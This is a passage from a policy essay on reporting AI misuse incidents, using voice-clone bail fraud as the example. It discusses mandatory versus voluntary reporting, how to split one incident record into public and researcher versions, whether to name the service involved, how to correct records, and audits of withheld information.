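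| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for large campaigns, voluntary for the rest |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing by tier, plus a public version |

The choice of goal affects most of the other choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing companies, because people who expect a fine avoid voluntary reporting. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect reports from pilots and other staff. NASA removes the reporters' identities from the reports, and the regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

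Copying this system has proved difficult. When the US railroad regulator set up a similar one, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs.

The evidence for compulsory reporting is better. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had let companies stay silent about stolen encrypted data even when the thief had also stolen the key. Complaints fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. The study is unusually relevant to AI misuse because criminals caused the harm but companies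 could make it less likely. It supports reporting to officials but doesn't show that the public needs to see each report.

The loophole also shows the risk of vague rules. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that avoided handing over documents by disputing whether a fault was "safety-related". An AI company could similarly dispute whether a fraudster's use of its service was an "incident". A rule for large campaigns should use a threshold that is easier to check, such as 50 known victims or $250,000 in known losses (both invented figures).

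*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Georgetown policy group CSET, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with one standard shared by government, industry and non-profits. This combination would suit misuse. A threshold for mandatory reports high enough to keep the workload manageable would exclude the bail fraud, but the mother or her bank could still report it.

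Such a system would have to collect reports from the places where victims already complain. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The mother has never been a customer of the cloning service, so she contacts her bank. If the bank asked on its complaint form whether the caller sounded like someone she knew, and staff could forward the answer, she wouldn't need to know that a reporting system existed. One office can take in different kinds of report and send each to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does with reports ranging from oil spills to railroad accidents.

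Near misses may be the most neglected source of information. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If fraud is similar, researchers could learn more from failed scam calls than from successful ones. A bank clerk who persuades a customer to hang up knows which question raised suspicion. Records of failed calls would also help analysts estimate how often such calls succeed.

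A government that followed McGregor's advice to begin with security incidents would need strict access rules from the start. Wei and Heim caution that sharing security weaknesses, and perhaps misuse, carries risks that sharing ordinary safety hazards does not. But the same access rules would be too strict for a plain description of a scam that families need to hear about.

### Burden, lawsuits and secrecy

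Companies object that reporting takes time and that the rules overlap. A frontier developer with one serious incident may have to notify California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each on its own schedule. However, the American state forms seem to require little work. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Both states can also accept a federal report instead if suitable federal rules are introduced.

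The greater burden may fall on the people who read the reports. Amazon's million false matches show how many errors a sender can submit when it has every reason to report and none to check. Charging a fee would deter useful reports as well as false ones. It would be better to return a batch when a sample shows that most of it is wrong, and to leave it out of published totals until the sender has reviewed it.

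Lawsuits are a more serious obstacle, and H.R. 9477 offers companies a great deal of protection from them. Its rule that plaintiffs must find their own evidence is defensible, because without the bill there would be no report to use. Its ban on using reports for regulation is harder to defend. If a cloning service told officials that its consent check had failed 500 times, the officials could warn people about the fraud but couldn't use the report to penalize the service for leaving the check broken. It would be fairer for this protection to end if the company had not fixed the weakness within, say, six months.

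Another objection is that these systems are too secret. California's and New York's laws both declare an intent "to create more transparency", as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts it. They make developers publish some documents about risk, but incident reports go to officials. Voluntary disclosure of incidents hasn't made up for this. CalMatters cites a Stanford group that found only three of 13 AI companies regularly reporting incidents.

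It helps to divide a misuse record because secrecy is reasonable for a method of making a weapon but much less reasonable for the date, the type of harm and the fact that an incident occurred. A law that treats the whole report as one secret document applies the same secrecy to all of them.

### Dividing one record

The rest of this example is an illustration, not a tested standard. Suppose an independent investigating body has obtained all six reports of the bail fraud. Its staff have matched them before removing any details, and now have one record with ten fields. They rate each field:

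| Field | Research value | Uplift | Privacy risk | Use in matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of fraud and general technique | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| 2. Date and place | High | Low | Medium | High |
| 3. Sum lost | High | Low | Medium | High |
| 4. Victim's age and relation to the person imitated | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 5. Names, phone numbers and bank accounts | Low | High | High | High |
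| 6. Name of the cloning service | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 7. Way past the consent check | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| 8. Script and audio of the call | High | Medium | High | High |
| 9. How the company found the account | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| 10. Evidence that AI was used | High | Low | Low | Low |

Names and phone numbers get a high rating for uplift because a list of people who have already paid a fraudster is useful to other fraudsters. The audio is still risky after the fraud is over because someone could use it to clone the son's voice again.

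The investigating body keeps the full record. It gives the other two groups the following:

| Field | Public | Vetted researchers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Type and technique | "Voice clone of a relative, by telephone" | Same | None |
| 2. Date and place | Quarter and country | Month and region | Public version at the end of the quarter |
| 3. Sum lost | "Under $10,000" | "$8,000 to $10,000" | None |
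| 4. Victim | "Older parent" | Ten-year age band, "mother of the person imitated" | None |
| 5. Names and numbers | Nothing | Nothing | Never released |
| 6. Cloning service | Name | Name | Researchers at once; public after a fix or 90 days, whichever is sooner |
| 7. Way past the check | One-sentence summary | Technical note | Both after every service known to have the weakness has fixed it |
| 8. Script and audio | One-sentence summary | Script without names; tests on the audio inside the body's own computers | Summary at once; the rest after staff have removed personal details |
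| 9. Detection | "Staff noticed repeated pleas for bail" | Types of signal, but no exact settings | Public version at once; researchers after one year |
| 10. Evidence of AI | Type of evidence and a graded verdict, or "not assessed" | Same, with the gaps explained | None |

The public version is enough to warn families and to count cases by type, country and quarter. Researchers can also study which scripts work and on whom, and whether software can detect the voice. To test detection, they send their program to the investigating body, whose staff run it on the recordings and return the results, so the researchers never receive the audio. Someone who stole a researcher's password could therefore see some scripts but would not get any recordings.

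The vetting would have to be stricter than the European Medicines Agency's, especially for field 7, and staff should keep a log of who opened that field. Researchers should also agree not to paste restricted text into an outside AI service, because the company running it might keep a copy.

The investigating body should send the technical note immediately to the cloning company and to any competitor that appears to have the same weakness. This would be a narrow form of the sharing among Frontier Model Forum members, extended to companies outside the forum.

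Even if each field is safe to publish separately, a combination of fields can identify a victim. If only two public records in a quarter describe an older parent in the same small country, a neighbor could probably recognize the parent. The body could publish a combination of details only when at least ten records share it, and otherwise replace "older parent" with "adult", or the country with a wider region. Ten is arbitrary, and a smaller minimum would preserve more detail but put victims at greater risk.

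Press coverage could also identify the mother, who has already spoken to a newspaper. If the public record links to her interview and uses the same incident number as the research file, a researcher can attach her name to the private script. The investigating body should therefore give the research file a separate number and leave the articles out of it. Researchers don't need the articles to remove duplicates, because the staff have already done so. A determined researcher could still compare the month and the sum with press coverage, so the undertaking not to identify victims matters even after the blurring.

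### Should the public see the name of the service?

Reasonable designers would disagree most about field 6. Some might publish the service's name at once, so that customers, app stores and regulators could put pressure on the company and other victims might realize what had happened to them. A delay also protects nobody if journalists have already named the service.

Another designer might withhold the service's name until the flaw is fixed, however long that takes. Fraudsters can learn from the name which service has a weak consent check, even if the record doesn't explain how to get past it. That matters little if free software can clone a voice with no such check, but a lot if the named service is the only convincing one an unskilled person can use.

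A third designer might never publish the company's name, because the company reported the fraud voluntarily. It looked for suspicious accounts, found one and told the investigating body. A competitor that never looks would have no incidents on its record. If naming companies discourages honest ones from reporting, the public list of services may be shorter and misleading.

The 90-day limit in the example is a compromise. Security researchers often give a software company about that long to fix a flaw before they publish it. The limit gives the service a reason to act and prevents it from staying anonymous by leaving the check broken. But if the weakness still works on day 91, publishing the service's name may lead fraudsters to it. Staff could shorten the delay if many unrelated accounts were already using the trick. They could also publish the number of accounts the service had closed beside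 its name, so that readers could see it had been looking for misuse.

The third designer's objection is strong enough that a new system might start by withholding names from voluntary reports and relying on a mandatory rule to name services involved in large campaigns. A government that already required reports would have less reason to withhold names, because a company couldn't avoid being named by staying silent.

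### Correcting mistakes

Some records will be wrong. Suppose that four months later the police arrest the caller and find that he mimicked the voice without AI on this call, though he had used the cloning service for the others. The bank also recovers $6,000. The record should no longer count as AI misuse, and the net loss is now $3,000.

California and New York allow a developer to amend its report but don't require it to. The proposed H.R. 9477 would require additional reports as important information became available. Requiring updates is better for a database that other people analyze, because a company has little reason to volunteer a correction that makes it look worse.

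The investigating body should let the victim, the bank, the cloning service and researchers challenge any field they can see. None of them should be able to veto a record, but the body could print a service's reply beside its name if the service disputes being named. Staff should decide simple factual disputes within perhaps 14 days and mark the field "disputed" until then. If publication has put a victim at risk, staff should hide the field before investigating.

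They should also keep the old number and replace the entry with a short notice: "Withdrawn: the caller did not use AI." If they simply deleted the entry, researchers' copies would no longer match the database, and researchers wouldn't know why. A dated list of changes would let researchers update their copies automatically. Staff should then correct every total that counted the case, including those in earlier yearly reports. NCMEC's yearly report kept Amazon's retracted matches in its headline figure, which shows why correcting the individual records isn't enough.

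If staff published the consent-check trick by mistake, they would have to warn the affected services immediately and treat the method as public, even after removing it from the website.

### Who checks what is withheld?

The investigating body shouldn't decide alone what to keep secret. It may withhold too much, because a leak would cause a scandal while few people would notice an unnecessary deletion. It may also grow close to the companies that supply its reports. Wei and Heim raise a similar concern that collaborative reporting systems can give an industry too much influence over its regulator.

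SB 53 contains part of a solution. A developer that removes information from its published risk documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The rule doesn't apply to incident reports, but it would suit them well. A public record could include a note such as "method withheld until fixed; next review 1 March", so that readers know something is missing without learning how to commit the fraud.

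An outside auditor would then compare a random sample of the withheld fields with the full records. A legislature's audit office could do this if it neither ran the database nor took money from AI companies. The auditor would check whether each deletion followed the published rules, whether the blurred version was accurate, and whether staff released delayed fields on time.

The sample doesn't have to be large. If staff had wrongly withheld 5% of a large set of fields, the chance of finding at least one of these errors in a random sample of 60 would be:

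1 − 0.95^60 = about 95%

Errors in a rare category could still go unnoticed, so the auditor should check every field withheld for more than a year or at a company's request. The auditor should also check some records that staff released in full, because publishing a working misuse method is a worse mistake than withholding a harmless date.

The auditor's yearly report could give the number of fields withheld for each reason, the share withheld against the rules, and how long corrections took. If the investigating body disagreed with a finding, it could publish its reasons, but it would still have to release a wrongly withheld field by a fixed date unless a court or the legislature's oversight committee agreed to keep the field secret.
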